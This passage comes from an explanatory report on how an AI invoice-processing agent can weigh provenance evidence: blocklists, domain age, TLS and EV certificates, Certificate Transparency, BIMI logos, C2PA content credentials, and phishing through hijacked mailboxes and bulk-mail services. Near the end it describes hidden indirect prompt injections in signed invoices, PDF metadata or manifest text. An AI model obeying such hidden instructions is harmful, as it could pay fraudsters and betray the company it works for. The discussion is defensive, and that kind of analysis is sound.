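Interisle says its blocklists have very low false-positive rates but gives no number. A rough hint comes from the registrar NiceNIC (2026), which reports that it paused 8,160 domains in April 2026 after abuse complaints and later restored 350 (4.3%). Some of the 350 were presumably paused by mistake, and others may have been hacked sites that their owners had cleaned up. Honest owners who never appealed would not appear in the figure. NiceNIC also isn't typical, since 87.6% of the domains it registered in 2025 ended up on Interisle's blocklists, the highest share of any registrar in the ranking. With so few honest customers, it had fewer chances than most registrars to pause a legitimate domain by mistake.

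A blocklist can correctly list a domain whose owner is honest. Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* (2026), from an Interisle project, counts 732,837 domains reported for phishing between February and April 2026. Criminals had registered 588,102 of them for phishing. The other 20% or so would include hacked websites and services where anyone can publish a page. That share was 36% in the previous quarter.

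If Northfield's website were hacked, its domain might appear on a blocklist while its bookkeeper went on sending genuine invoices. Some lists help by giving hacked domains a separate code. The agent should still stop and ask about any invoice from a hacked domain, because a thief who controls the website may also control the email. It should phone Northfield to check, and keep the supplier's record.

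### Judging a domain by its neighbours

A TLD's abuse rate can change sharply even when its honest owners do nothing differently. According to Interisle, .loan had about 7,000 domains in January 2024 and 132,258 by September 2025. Interisle linked more than 82% of the later total to abuse, mostly by Funnull, and about 23,600 domains had no known link to abuse. If a lender had used a .loan address since 2019, its email would have become suspect within two years because of domains that strangers bought.

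Registries can argue that such statistics depend as much on the counting method as on the TLD. ICANN's abuse monitor counts only domains that the lists label as phishing, malware or the control of hijacked computers, the kinds of abuse its contracts cover. The NetBeacon Institute, founded by the registry behind .org, uses fewer sources and counts only phishing and malware. In November 2025 it found 554 new malicious domains in .icu, while Interisle found 8,683 for phishing alone. NetBeacon also names a TLD only if it has been among the ten worst in at least four of the past six months, so that a brief attack doesn't damage its reputation.

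Interisle replies that abuse often moves elsewhere in less than four months, as Tycoon2FA's did, and that hiding short spikes hides much of the problem. Interisle has the better case on coverage, because a domain that steals money in a way nobody has labelled as phishing is still dangerous to an agent. Its study had sponsors with an interest in the subject, including the blocklist providers Spamhaus and SURBL, but Interisle says they did not influence the results.

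Registries also have some control over the level of abuse under their top-level domains. The .xyz registry grew from 4.4 million domains to 8.7 million in 2025, with a lower abuse rate among its new domains than .com had. Interisle couldn't establish how .xyz achieved this. Nominet, which runs .uk, has said that it doesn't want growth from registrations that soon lapse or are used for abuse. The registry's control doesn't help the honest lender, who chose the name but doesn't set the registry's prices.

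Judging sites by the IP addresses they share would be even less fair. Mashood and Nabeel found two addresses that each served more than 230,000 malicious domains. Both belonged to Cloudflare, which relays traffic for other people's websites. About a fifth of the web is behind Cloudflare, according to Voci, so a rule against its addresses would also affect many honest sites.

The agent's software can treat the .loan lender more fairly by considering its TLD and age together. Criminals rarely renew a domain after its first year. As the malicious registrations expired, the renewal rate for .loan domains fell from a historical 40–70% to 4.6%. The TLD's current abuse rate is a poor estimate of the risk from a .loan domain registered in 2019, because that domain predates the flood of malicious registrations and its owner has renewed it several times. The rate is much more informative for a .loan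 domain registered last week.

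## What does a website's certificate say about who runs it?

Northfield's email links to a web page with a letter confirming the new bank details. If the address begins with "https://", the agent's software checks the site's certificate before it downloads the letter. A certificate is a signed file that ties a domain name to a cryptographic key. An organisation called a certificate authority signs it after confirming that the applicant controls the domain. For the great majority of certificates, the authority confirms nothing else about the applicant.

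### What happens when a page opens

HTTPS pages travel over TLS (Transport Layer Security), a protocol that encrypts the connection. The web server starts by sending its certificate, whose main fields might be these:

```
Names:        northfieldpaper.example, www.northfieldpaper.example
Issuer:       Example Certificate Authority
Valid from:   2026-11-02
Valid until:  2027-01-31
Policy:       2.23.140.1.2.1  (domain-validated)
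```

The browser checks that the certificate lists the domain in the address and is in date. It also checks the issuer's signature, then the signature on the issuer's own certificate, and so on up to a root certificate that came with the browser or operating system. Because anyone can copy a certificate, the server must also sign part of the exchange with the matching private key. An agent's web tool should run the same checks, although some tools let developers turn them off.

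If the checks succeed, the agent has strong evidence that the page came from a server for northfieldpaper.example and that nobody altered it on the way. It would have equally strong evidence about a page from the lookalike northfieldpapers.example.

Certificate checks often fail for innocent reasons. W3Techs' *Usage statistics and market shares of SSL certificate authorities for websites* reports a certificate for the wrong domain on 2.0% of websites and an expired one on 0.7%. The agent shouldn't use bank details from such a page, since it can't tell which server sent them, but it shouldn't record the failure as an attack either.

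### What the authority confirmed

Certificate authorities and browser makers agree on their rules in a body called the CA/Browser Forum. The Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* lists several ways for an applicant to show control of a domain, a check known as domain validation. In one, the authority gives the applicant a random value, the applicant publishes it in the DNS, and the authority looks it up from several places on the internet. The fraudster can pass this check because he does control the lookalike domain, and a thief who has broken into Northfield's DNS account can pass it for Northfield's real domain.

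For organisation validation, the authority also confirms the applicant's name and address, for instance by checking with a government agency or visiting the address. For extended validation (EV), the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Extended Validation Guidelines* (2026) require the authority to confirm with the official company register that the firm exists under that exact name. It must also verify the firm's place of business and a way to contact it, and check that the people requesting the certificate are authorised to do so. The guidelines state that an EV certificate still offers no assurance that the company is honest or safe to do business with. The DMARC standard makes the same distinction between identity and credibility.

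Few site owners buy the stricter kinds of certificate. Cloudflare (2025) reported that almost 98% of certificates issued were domain-validated. TechnologyChecker's *SSL Certificate Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) gives 96.8% for the first quarter of 2026, when only 188,610 of 10.9 billion certificates, or one in 58,000, had extended validation (EV). These counts make EV look rarer than it is, because a site that renews its certificate every two months is counted six times a year. In *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026*, Helme (2026) counted websites instead and found EV certificates on 4,186 of 819,002 (0.5%), down from 15,604 in 2020.

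### Phishing sites have certificates too

Çolhak, Demirkıran and colleagues (2026), in *PhiShark2026*, scanned 33,387 phishing pages between April and August 2026, along with 34,115 pages that two screening services classified as clean. They retrieved certificate data for 95.4% of the phishing pages and 98.6% of the clean ones. They didn't report how many of the certificates were valid, so the share of phishing pages with a working padlock may be somewhat lower than 95.4%.

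On these figures, a certificate has a likelihood ratio of 0.97. If a page had a 25% chance of being hostile, finding a certificate would lower that to 24.4%. People nevertheless tend to read the padlock as a sign of an honest site, according to *Security Analysis on Practices of Certificate Authorities in the HTTPS Phishing Ecosystem*, and criminals benefit from the mistake. In August 2026, eSecurity Planet's *Suspected Phishing Sites Use Valid TLS Certificates to Mimic WhatsApp and Instagram* reported on one set of lookalike sites with valid certificates.

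About 45% of the phishing pages were on free hosting services, where the certificate usually belongs to the host. For example, Google's certificate for sites.google.com gave no evidence of who wrote the page linked from the replayed security alert.

### Why browsers stopped showing company names

Browsers used to display the legal name from an EV certificate next to the web address, or instead of it. In theory, a bank's customer could then notice when the bank's name was missing.

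In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll showed that the name could also mislead. He incorporated a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and obtained an EV certificate for it. The well-known payment processor Stripe is incorporated in Delaware. Willison (2017) reports that incorporating the company cost $100 and the certificate $77, and that Apple's Safari browser then showed "Stripe, Inc" in place of the address. Because Safari hid the address, a fraudster could have used any domain. Bram.us' *Extended Validation Is Broken* (2018) quotes Carroll as saying the whole process took less than an hour of work.

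The authority, Comodo, revoked the certificate in March 2018, according to Sectigo's *On Comodo CA's Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate*. But Comodo had followed the rules in issuing it. Helme, in *The power to revoke lies with the CA*, points out that registered company names needn't be unique worldwide. DigiCert (2018), a rival authority, said it holds up an EV request if another of its customers already has a certificate in the same organisation's name. That protects a famous company only if it bought its certificate from DigiCert.

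Google then tested whether users paid attention to the name. In *The Web's Identity Crisis*, Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019) hid the name from 1% of Chrome users for two weeks and compared them with another 1% who still saw it. Each group included millions of people. If the name mattered, those who couldn't see it should have left EV sites more often, or submitted fewer forms and card details. Most measures were about the same in both groups. The clearest difference was that people who saw the name clicked on it more often to open the panel with details about the site.

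In surveys of more than 1,800 people, the researchers also found no evidence that the EV display in Chrome or Safari affected how comfortable people felt about logging in. The Chrome experiment only removed the name from real sites, which resembles an attack using a perfect copy of a site. Someone already suspicious of an odd address might still have used the name, but a warning that works only for suspicious people is a weak defence against phishing. Hunt recalls in *How Everything We're Told About Website Identity Assurance is Wrong* that both Chrome and Firefox had announced the end of the display by August 2019.

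### Would an agent read the certificate better?

Software can read the legal name on every visit, along with the place of incorporation and registration number that EV certificates normally include. The agent's software would have detected Carroll's company if it had the real Stripe's state and number on file, but if it had compared only the names, it would have made the same mistake as a person. A typical web tool checks the certificate and gives the model only the page, so developers would first have to pass these fields on.

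For a supplier with a known domain, comparing the domain is simpler and works without EV. EV's extra fields are more useful when an honest supplier moves to a new domain. If the registration number in the new site's certificate matches the one in the supplier file, the agent has good evidence that the same legal entity controls both domains. Neither DMARC nor domain age can provide that evidence. The agent will seldom have it, though, because only one popular site in 200 uses EV.

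An EV certificate may also be only weak evidence that a stranger is honest. Comodo SSL Store's *Make a Statement About Your Brand*, a sales page, quotes a Georgia Tech finding that fewer than 0.013% of EV certificates are associated with bad domains, but that study looked for links to malware and underground markets, so it may have missed a firm that sends false invoices. Criminals also have little reason to buy EV certificates while almost nobody looks at them. If agents began to pay invoices because of them, Carroll's $177 would be a small expense for a criminal trying to steal $18,400.

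Other fields seem more promising at first. Çolhak and colleagues compared certificates on sites outside free hosting, and the last column gives the resulting likelihood ratios:

| Certificate | Phishing | Clean | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued by Let's Encrypt, a free authority | 68.0% | 38.3% | 1.8 |
| Valid for 91 days or less | 92.8% | 61.3% | 1.5 |
| Valid for more than 180 days | 6.9% | 38.2% | 0.18 |
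| Also found on another scanned domain | 11.8% | 1.4% | 8.5 |

The clean sites came from a ranking of the ten million highest-authority domains on the web, and more than 90% of those with a known age were over five years old, so Northfield may not resemble them. Pelekoudas, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *TLS Certificate and Domain Feature Analysis of Phishing Domains*, made a fairer comparison for a small supplier by dividing honest Danish domains into popular and little-visited ones. About 94% of phishing certificates had a lifetime of around 90 days, as did 76% of those on popular sites and 95% of those on little-visited sites. Certificate lifetime therefore did not distinguish phishing sites from little-visited honest ones.

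The issuer also did little to distinguish phishing sites from little-visited ones. Let's Encrypt and Google, which both offer free certificates, had issued 87.4% of the phishing certificates, and Let's Encrypt alone had issued 87.6% of those on little-visited sites. The evidence is limited because the study found certificates for only 270 of 762 phishing domains and assumed that unreported domains were honest. Still, an agent that distrusted free 90-day certificates would distrust most small businesses.

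A certificate shared between unrelated domains may be a better warning, but the agent would need scans of many sites to notice it. Honest sites also share certificates when one host manages them.

### Shorter lifetimes

Automatic renewal is removing any information left in the certificate's issuer and dates. Programs on the web server now request and install certificates, often because the hosting company set them up that way. The issuer therefore reflects the host's default settings more than the site owner's choice.

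In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum voted to shorten certificate lifetimes in stages. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 authorities in favour, none against and five abstentions, with Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all in favour. An authority can also reuse an earlier domain check when it issues a new certificate, and the ballot limits this too. The last column adds the two limits together, to show how old the domain check behind a valid certificate can be:

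| Certificates issued | Maximum lifetime | Reuse of domain check | Oldest possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 15, 2026 | 398 days | 398 days | 796 days |
| From March 15, 2026 | 200 days | 200 days | 400 days |
| From March 15, 2027 | 100 days | 100 days | 200 days |
| From March 15, 2029 | 47 days | 10 days | 57 days |

The main argument for the change is that a certificate records who controlled a domain at one moment, and domains can change owners. A previous owner who kept the private key could impersonate the site until the certificate expired. Certificate authorities can revoke a certificate early, but the ballot's sponsors consider the revocation system too slow and unreliable to protect users.

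As certificate lifetimes get shorter, an agent gets fresher evidence of who controls a domain but can no longer use a long lifetime as a sign of an established site. TechnologyChecker reports that certificates valid for more than 200 days fell from 8.27% of those logged in the third quarter of 2025 to 0.10% a year later. After September 2027, no publicly trusted certificate with a lifetime over 100 days should still be valid.

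The certificate's start date is an even worse guide to a site's age. Suppose Northfield, whose site is six years old, renews each 90-day certificate after 60 days. Its current certificate will be less than 30 days old half the time. If it renewed 47-day certificates after 31 days, that share would rise to about 97%, and an agent that distrusted certificates less than 30 days old would distrust nearly every site on that schedule.

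### Certificate Transparency

The date of a domain's first certificate is more useful, and public records often contain it. Before an authority issues a certificate, it normally sends a preliminary version to several Certificate Transparency logs, public databases that only allow additions. Each log returns a signed timestamp, and the authority puts the timestamps in the final certificate. Most major browsers reject a certificate without such timestamps. In Helme's scan, 657,853 of 658,294 certificates contained them.

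The logs exist to expose authorities that issue certificates to the wrong people. Cloudflare says the logs played a key role in detecting unauthorized certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of its public DNS service. Anyone can also search them for a domain's certificates. A search for northfieldpaper.example might return entries going back six years, while the lookalike's first entry might be from last week. The date of the first entry is a useful substitute when a country's registry doesn't publish creation dates.

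An old first certificate, like an old registration date, may predate the domain's current owner. Search tools may also omit older certificates. Cloudflare's tool, for example, lists only those in logs that are still active. A wildcard certificate for *.freehost.example covers every name directly under that domain, so the logs don't show when a particular customer's page appeared. Nearly half the certificates in Helme's scan were wildcards.

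A company can also monitor the logs for new names that resemble its suppliers'. *A Login Page Transparency and Visual Similarity Based Zero Day Phishing Defense* (2025) describes an earlier detection method that used the logs to find phishing sites before they went online. The invoice agent's company could generate near-copies of "northfieldpaper" under common domain endings and ask a monitoring service to report any that receive a certificate. The alert might arrive before the fraudster's first email. But SPF, DKIM and DMARC all work without a website certificate, so a fraudster who only sends email doesn't need one, and the absence of a log entry is not evidence that an invoice is genuine.

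### Verified logos in email

A different kind of certificate applies to email itself. Brand Indicators for Message Identification, or BIMI, lets a domain owner publish a logo for mail programs to show beside its messages. Northfield would add a DNS record:

```
default._bimi.northfieldpaper.example.  TXT  "v=BIMI1;
  l=https://northfieldpaper.example/logo.svg;
  a=https://northfieldpaper.example/logo.pem"
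```

The "l=" value is the address of the logo, and "a=" is the address of a certificate for it. For a verified mark certificate, the authority confirms the company's legal identity and its right to a registered trademark for the logo. A common mark certificate is easier to get because the company only has to show that it has used the logo publicly for some time. Gmail displays logos with either kind but adds a blue tick only for a verified mark certificate.

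BIMI requires the email to pass DMARC and the domain to enforce a DMARC policy. Only a minority of domains enforce one, and surely far fewer have a verified mark certificate, which also requires a trademark and a fee. A missing logo is therefore no reason to suspect a small supplier.

In 2023, within weeks of Gmail introducing the blue tick, attackers obtained it for a forged email. The security engineer Chris Plummer received a message impersonating the delivery company UPS that displayed both the real logo and the tick. The certificate was genuine, but Gmail accepted an SPF pass as sufficient authentication, and the attackers had sent the message through a shared mail service that UPS's SPF record allowed. Google responded by requiring DKIM for the tick.

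A verified logo adds little to a DMARC pass for the right domain if the supplier is already on file. If the sender is a stranger, the logo is evidence of a legal identity and a trademark, though different firms can own similar trademarks in different countries or industries. The agent's software should get this evidence from the BIMI record and the certificate, not from an image of the logo. Anyone can paste Northfield's logo and a blue tick into the body of an email, and an agent that works from screenshots might think the mail program put them there.

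## What do content credentials prove about a file?

DMARC results and website certificates are evidence about how a file arrived. If the finance manager saves Northfield's PDF invoice to a shared folder and the agent opens it there a month later, the agent has neither. A content credential is a signed record of who or what made a file and how it has changed since. It is normally stored inside the file, so exact copies include it.

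The format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. People mainly use it for photographs and AI-generated images, but it also covers PDFs, office documents and, more recently, plain text.

### How a program signs an invoice

Suppose Northfield's accounting program, here called LedgerPro, supports content credentials. Under the specification from C2PA (2026), it adds a record called a manifest to the PDF. In simplified form, the manifest might contain this:

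```
Assertions
  c2pa.actions.v2        c2pa.created, 2026-12-01
  c2pa.hash.data         sha256, Kp3v...; skips bytes 48210 to 61809
Claim
  claim_generator_info   LedgerPro 7.2
  created_assertions     the hash of each assertion above
Claim signature
  signer                 Northfield Paper Ltd
  timestamp              2026-12-01T10:02:11Z
```

LedgerPro builds it in four steps:

1. It writes the assertions, which are statements about the file. One here gives the date the program created the invoice. Another contains a hash of the PDF, which ties the manifest to this particular file. The hash skips the bytes that the manifest itself will fill.
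2. It writes the claim, which lists the hash of every assertion.
3. It signs the claim with Northfield's private key and attaches the matching certificate.
4. It can also send a hash of the signature to a timestamp authority, an outside service that signs it together with the current time. After Northfield's certificate expires, the timestamp is evidence that the signature dates from before then.

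If a thief changes the account number in the PDF, the file no longer matches the hash in the assertion. If the thief updates the assertion, it no longer matches the claim, and if the thief updates the claim, the signature fails. But the thief can delete the whole manifest and attach a new one signed with a different key. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) lists this among the known attacks on C2PA. The agent's software can detect the replacement only by checking who signed the new manifest.

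When another program edits the file, it checks the earlier manifest, records the result, and keeps that manifest as an "ingredient" alongside a new one of its own. The newest manifest is the active one, and its hash has to match the current file. If every program takes part, the manifests form a history of the invoice. But if Northfield's bookkeeper added a "Second copy" stamp with an editor that ignores credentials, the hash would no longer match and a genuine invoice would look tampered with.

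A program can append changes to the end of a PDF without altering the original bytes. Each appended part can have its own manifest, but earlier manifests are evidence only about the earlier versions. The agent's software should rely on a manifest only if its hash covers the latest version.

### Whose signature is it?

A program that checks manifests is called a validator. Like a browser, it starts with a list of authorities whose certificates it accepts. C2PA introduced an official trust list with version 2.0 of the specification in January 2024. Any certificate authority that meets C2PA's requirements can now join the list (C2PA, 2025). Timestamp authorities have a separate list.

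Version 2.0 also changed what the certificates identify. Those on the official list identify hardware and software, such as a camera or an editing program, not people or organisations. So the signer of Northfield's invoice might well be LedgerPro's maker instead of Northfield. If LedgerPro is an online service that lets customers type any company name, a fraudster could open an account, create a Northfield invoice with new bank details and receive a trusted credential. The credential would correctly identify LedgerPro as the source of the file, much as a broad SPF record correctly authorizes another customer on a shared mail server.

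For known suppliers, the specification has a better option, which is to let a validator keep a private "address book" of individual signers its user has decided to trust after contacting them separately. The company could phone Northfield, confirm the details of its certificate and add it. A signature made with that certificate would then be strong evidence that an invoice came from Northfield, even if no authority on the official list had issued the certificate. Northfield would have to sign with its own key and tell the company whenever it replaced the certificate.

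### What a validator can report

The specification defines dozens of status codes. For the invoice agent they come down to five results:

| Result | What it means | What the agent can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | A signer on one of the validator's lists signed the file, and the hash matches | The file came from that signer. The agent must still check whether the signer is Northfield |
| Valid, unknown signer | The hash matches, but the signer is on no list | Nobody has changed the hashed parts since somebody signed them. Anyone can make a certificate in Northfield's name |
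| Altered | The hash doesn't match | Someone changed the file, or the manifest belongs to another file. The agent shouldn't use the bank details, but this isn't proof of fraud |
| Revoked certificate | The issuer has withdrawn the signer's certificate | The signature no longer supports the invoice, and someone should ask the signer why |
| No manifest | The validator found no credential | Nothing, unless this supplier always signs |

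C2PA's software kit sums up its checks on a file's credentials as Invalid, Valid or Trusted, according to Docs.rs' *ValidationState*. A fraudster can get "Valid" with a homemade certificate, so an agent's developers shouldn't treat that result as approval. "Invalid" can also mean that a developer turned validation off.

The agent's software therefore needs the detailed codes. The code "signingCredential.ocsp.skipped" means the validator did not try to check online whether the issuer had revoked the certificate. The code "assertion.dataHash.additionalExclusionsPresent" means the hash excludes parts of the file in addition to the manifest. C2PA classes both codes as informational, so a file can be "Trusted" even if its certificate has been revoked and part of its contents is unprotected.

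### Credentials for text

C2PA has supported office formats such as Word files since 2023. Plain text is harder to support because it has nowhere to store a manifest out of view. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* describes the three methods in version 2.4 of the specification, from April 2026. Encypher helped write the text rules and sells services based on them.

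| Type of text | Where the manifest goes |
|---|---|
| Plain text | Invisible characters at the end |
| Source code, settings files and similar | A comment that contains the manifest or a link to it |
| Web pages | A tag in the page's header that contains the manifest or a link to it |

The plain-text method uses 256 invisible characters called variation selectors, one for each possible value of a byte, so a 10-kilobyte manifest adds about 10,000 of them. An attacker can hide a sentence in these characters just as well as in the different ones used in the Welsh flag emoji. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, Constable and Hadley (2026) alerted the committee that maintains the Unicode character standard to the practice of embedding metadata this way.

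A filter that deletes every invisible character will destroy these credentials, but one that allows variation selectors may also let hidden instructions through. The agent's software can avoid both problems by extracting and checking the manifest first, then giving the model only the visible text. Encypher's library returns the manifest and the visible text separately.

A credential in plain text survives if somebody copies the whole document, but not if they copy only the first paragraph, because the manifest is at the end. If they paste two signed documents together, the validator finds two manifests and reports an error. The rules for text are also new. The January 2026 version of C2PA's specification had a method only for plain text, and version 2.4 added the other two.

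### Most files have no credential

A screenshot of Northfield's invoice has no manifest, and neither does a scan of a printed copy. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), re-encoding a file or uploading it to most platforms also removes the manifest. When The Decoder saved a video generated by OpenAI's Sora with the browser's "Save as" command instead of Sora's download button, the copy had no credentials.

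In 2025 the Washington Post confirmed that a Sora video had a credential naming OpenAI, then posted it to eight social media platforms, according to text in the AI Incident Database. *Platform Transparency Falters* reports that only YouTube told viewers the video was AI-generated, and its notice was hard to find. The news site Indicator audited 516 posts and found repeated labelling failures on five platforms. In Indicator's later test of more than 200 AI-generated images and videos, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. These audits counted visible labels, and a platform can keep a credential without showing a label, so the results are only a rough guide to how many credentials survive.

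Email is more likely to preserve credentials, since mail servers normally deliver attachments unchanged. The bigger obstacle is that so few files have a credential. *C2PA content credentials*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, reports that 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) had a manifest in its scan of July 1, 2026, up from 0.09% on May 19. C2PA says that more than 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications of the standard, but most of those organisations' files may still be unsigned. Neither figure measures how many invoices have credentials.

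If 0.22% of honest images have a credential and no hostile ones do, a missing credential has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.9978, or 1.002. Its absence should barely change the agent's estimate of how likely the image is to be hostile.

### Cameras that signed false photographs

In August 2025 Nikon released software that let its Z6III camera sign photographs. On September 4, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that a user, Adam Horshack, had made the camera sign an image it hadn't taken. He used the multiple exposure mode, which can combine a new shot with an existing picture, to bring in a file from another camera. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* points out that he didn't have to break the cryptography to do this.

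Nikon suspended the service. Horshack later got a signature for an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Nikon told users it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*.

Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025, according to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), but validators still disagreed about a signed AI image when it was checked months later. Adobe's validator reported the signature as valid, another approved validator reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. C2PA makes the revocation check optional for privacy reasons, so a validator can skip it and still follow the rules.

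Google's Pixel Camera app has the highest security rating in C2PA's certification programme. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, August 25, 2026) includes an AI-generated image that passed validation as an unedited photo from that app. Buchanan argues that nobody can realistically fix the problem on existing Android phones, because a person with full control of a phone can make it sign any file.

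A camera can also take a genuine photograph of a fake image on a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* now checks whether the subject was three-dimensional, but only for still images. If a service like LedgerPro signs whatever its customers type, a fraudster can get a fake invoice signed without having to fool a camera.

### Weaknesses in the specification

Golaszewski and colleagues, mostly at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, also analysed the C2PA specification mathematically and tested several validators. They concluded that the specification fails to meet even its own two security goals of detecting changes to the manifest and to the protected parts of the file.

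An attacker can replace a content credential's timestamp without detection, because the timestamp refers to the signature but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. An honest timestamp authority certifies only the current time, so the replacement would usually make an old file look newer. The agent shouldn't treat the displayed date as the date Northfield signed the invoice.

Another flaw is that the hash can skip parts of a file. The Pixel 10 Pro leaves a photo's location outside the hash so that people can remove it for privacy. Golaszewski and colleagues inserted a false location, and an approved validator displayed it without flagging it. A fraudster could similarly change any part of a PDF that the hash skips.

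Credentials can also fail validation as they age. An image from a pilot by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed it. C2PA's design allows a signature with a trusted timestamp to remain checkable indefinitely, but evidently this doesn't always happen. The company should validate each invoice on arrival and store the result with the invoice.

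C2PA version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro incorporated some of the researchers' suggestions, but version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns. The researchers advise against relying on content credentials for high-stakes uses such as financial disclosures or legal evidence. An $18,400 payment to a new account seems similar enough to deserve the same caution.

### The dispute over signed content

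Supporters want to give honest publishers a way to be recognised. The British government is testing credentials on some of its content for this reason, according to Government Communications' *Content Credentials*. OpenAI has added credentials to its generated images since 2024 and argues that information about a file's origin helps journalists and platforms evaluate the file.

Critics object that a signature makes false content seem more credible. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* cites guidance from several national cybersecurity agencies that C2PA can't stop a legitimate signer from signing a misleading statement. C2PA replies that it never promised to. Its guiding principles rule out judging whether provenance data is good or bad, and leave consumers to decide whether the assertions are true. Golaszewski and colleagues respond that promotional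 material has sometimes overstated what the system does, so people may trust it too much. This criticism seems fair for a badge beside a photograph, but software that processes invoices can more easily separate the signer's identity from the truth of the contents.

The other objection is that a missing credential means nothing while most files are unsigned. Goedecke argues that credentials need near-universal adoption to work, and that platforms have little incentive to preserve manifests that add tens or hundreds of kilobytes to every file. Supporters reply that adoption is growing, and that software can use an invisible watermark or a fingerprint of the content to find a copy of a stripped manifest in an online repository. They also point to C2PA's certification programme, which the Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* says makes products behave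 consistently. The contradictory results for the Nikon image count against that claim, and Golaszewski and colleagues found that certification relies largely on what companies report about themselves.

The critics are right about files from strangers, but if a known supplier signs consistently, the company can treat a missing signature as evidence of forgery even if no other supplier signs. Suppose all 72 of Northfield's past invoices carried its own signature and 99% of forgeries lacked it. A missing signature would then be as strong a sign of forgery as a DMARC failure from Northfield, with a likelihood ratio of about 73.

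### Hidden instructions in a signed file

An accurate record of a file's origin doesn't show whether the file contains an indirect prompt injection. The hash covers one-pixel white text just as it covers the account number. If a thief using the bookkeeper's account adds a hidden instruction to the invoice before LedgerPro signs it, the credential will still correctly show that the file is Northfield's and that it hasn't been altered since signing.

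An attacker who can't sign as Northfield may still be able to add text to a part of the file that the hash doesn't cover, such as its metadata. If the validator reports additional exclusions, the agent's software should remove the excluded parts or treat them as unsigned.

A manifest can contain free text, such as a title or an image description, and the signer can write anything there. The software should therefore check the manifest in ordinary code and keep its text away from the model. The model needs only the validator's result and, if the signer matches a supplier, that supplier's name as it appears in the company's own records.

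## What if hostile text comes from a reputable name?

A hostile invoice can carry an accurate content credential, and hostile text can pass the other provenance checks too. DMARC, certificates and domain age give evidence about a name, such as northfieldpaper.example or github.com, and reputation attaches to that name. These checks give the same results whether the author is an employee, an intruder, a customer who rents space under the name, or any member of the public with a free account.

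Cloudflare expects abuse of trusted platforms to become standard practice among attackers. Its 2026 threat report describes criminals and government hackers who use stolen accounts or well-known cloud services instead of building their own servers, so their traffic blends in with everyone else's. The evidence consists of individual cases, so it doesn't show how fast the practice is growing. Some of it is also old. KrebsOnSecurity (2020) reported that Twilio, which owns the bulk mail service SendGrid, had acknowledged an increase in hacked customer accounts.

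### Stolen mailboxes

Darktrace describes four phishing campaigns that passed authentication and targeted a single customer within two weeks in 2025. Two came from the hacked accounts of current suppliers and two from hacked organisations that the customer didn't know. The emails had dull subject lines and linked to a popular file-sharing site, where another link led to a fake Microsoft sign-in page. At another customer, Darktrace found an intruder using a regular correspondent's account to write to 30 people, often by replying in existing conversations.

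This last trick, known as thread hijacking, would be very hard for an invoice agent to detect. If a thief replied to Northfield's most recent email and quoted the right order number and amount, the agent would find a DMARC pass, a domain on file, a matching order and a genuine conversation, and only the bank account would be new. Cloudflare says it intercepted one hijacked conversation that would have cost a client $5.5 million.

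### Bulk mail services

Many companies pay a service such as SendGrid or Amazon SES to send their receipts and newsletters. They authorize the service in their DNS records so that this mail passes DMARC for their own domain. Anyone who steals a company's password or access key for the service can send mail that passes too.

Benenson (2026), in *SendGrid isn’t emailing you about ICE or BLM. It’s a phishing attack*, describes a stream of such emails pretending to come from SendGrid. One announced that SendGrid would add a button supporting ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, to every email its customers sent. Its opt-out link led to a fake sign-in page that captured passwords and two-factor codes, so the attackers could send the next batch from each victim's account. Mimecast's *Threat Actors Exploit Social Causes to Manipulate User Behavior* (2026) reports that a similar campaign with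 a Pride theme targeted 504 organisations in December 2025 and 4,768 in January. Large technology companies can lose control of these accounts too. Silent Push's *PoisonSeed Campaign Targets CRM and Bulk Email Providers* traces some SendGrid phishing in March 2025 to the account of Akamai, which delivers much of the web's traffic.

The emails Benenson received passed SPF and DKIM, but they came from the domains of other SendGrid customers, including a Kenyan business. An agent that compared the verified domain with sendgrid.com would have noticed the mismatch. That comparison wouldn't help if thieves took over Northfield's own SendGrid account, because the verified domain would then match the one on file.

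Other domains in the email may also show that it is hostile. IRONSCALES's *SendGrid as the Delivery Rail* describes a phishing email from a long-established domain that passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Its link went to sendgrid-verify.com, a domain registered three days before the campaign. The agent's software should therefore look up every domain in a message, not only the sender's.

Attackers can avoid this check by putting the fake page on a trusted host as well. Securelist's *“Legitimate” phishing*, from the security company Kaspersky, describes emails sent through Amazon SES that led to sign-in forms on amazonaws.com. The attackers mostly got access to the service with keys that developers had left in public code or configuration backups. One attacker sent a finance department an email that appeared to come from an employee and included an invented conversation with a supplier about an unpaid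 invoice. The attached PDFs contained payment details but no links. A company could stop such emails by blocking Amazon SES, but it would also lose every legitimate email sent through the service.

### Files on trusted hosts

Cloudflare reports that a group it calls PatheticSlug stored malware on Google Drive and Dropbox and used GitHub to control infected computers. For a file on Google Drive, as for a page on sites.google.com, the domain's age, certificate and clean blocklist record are evidence about Google, not about whoever wrote the file.

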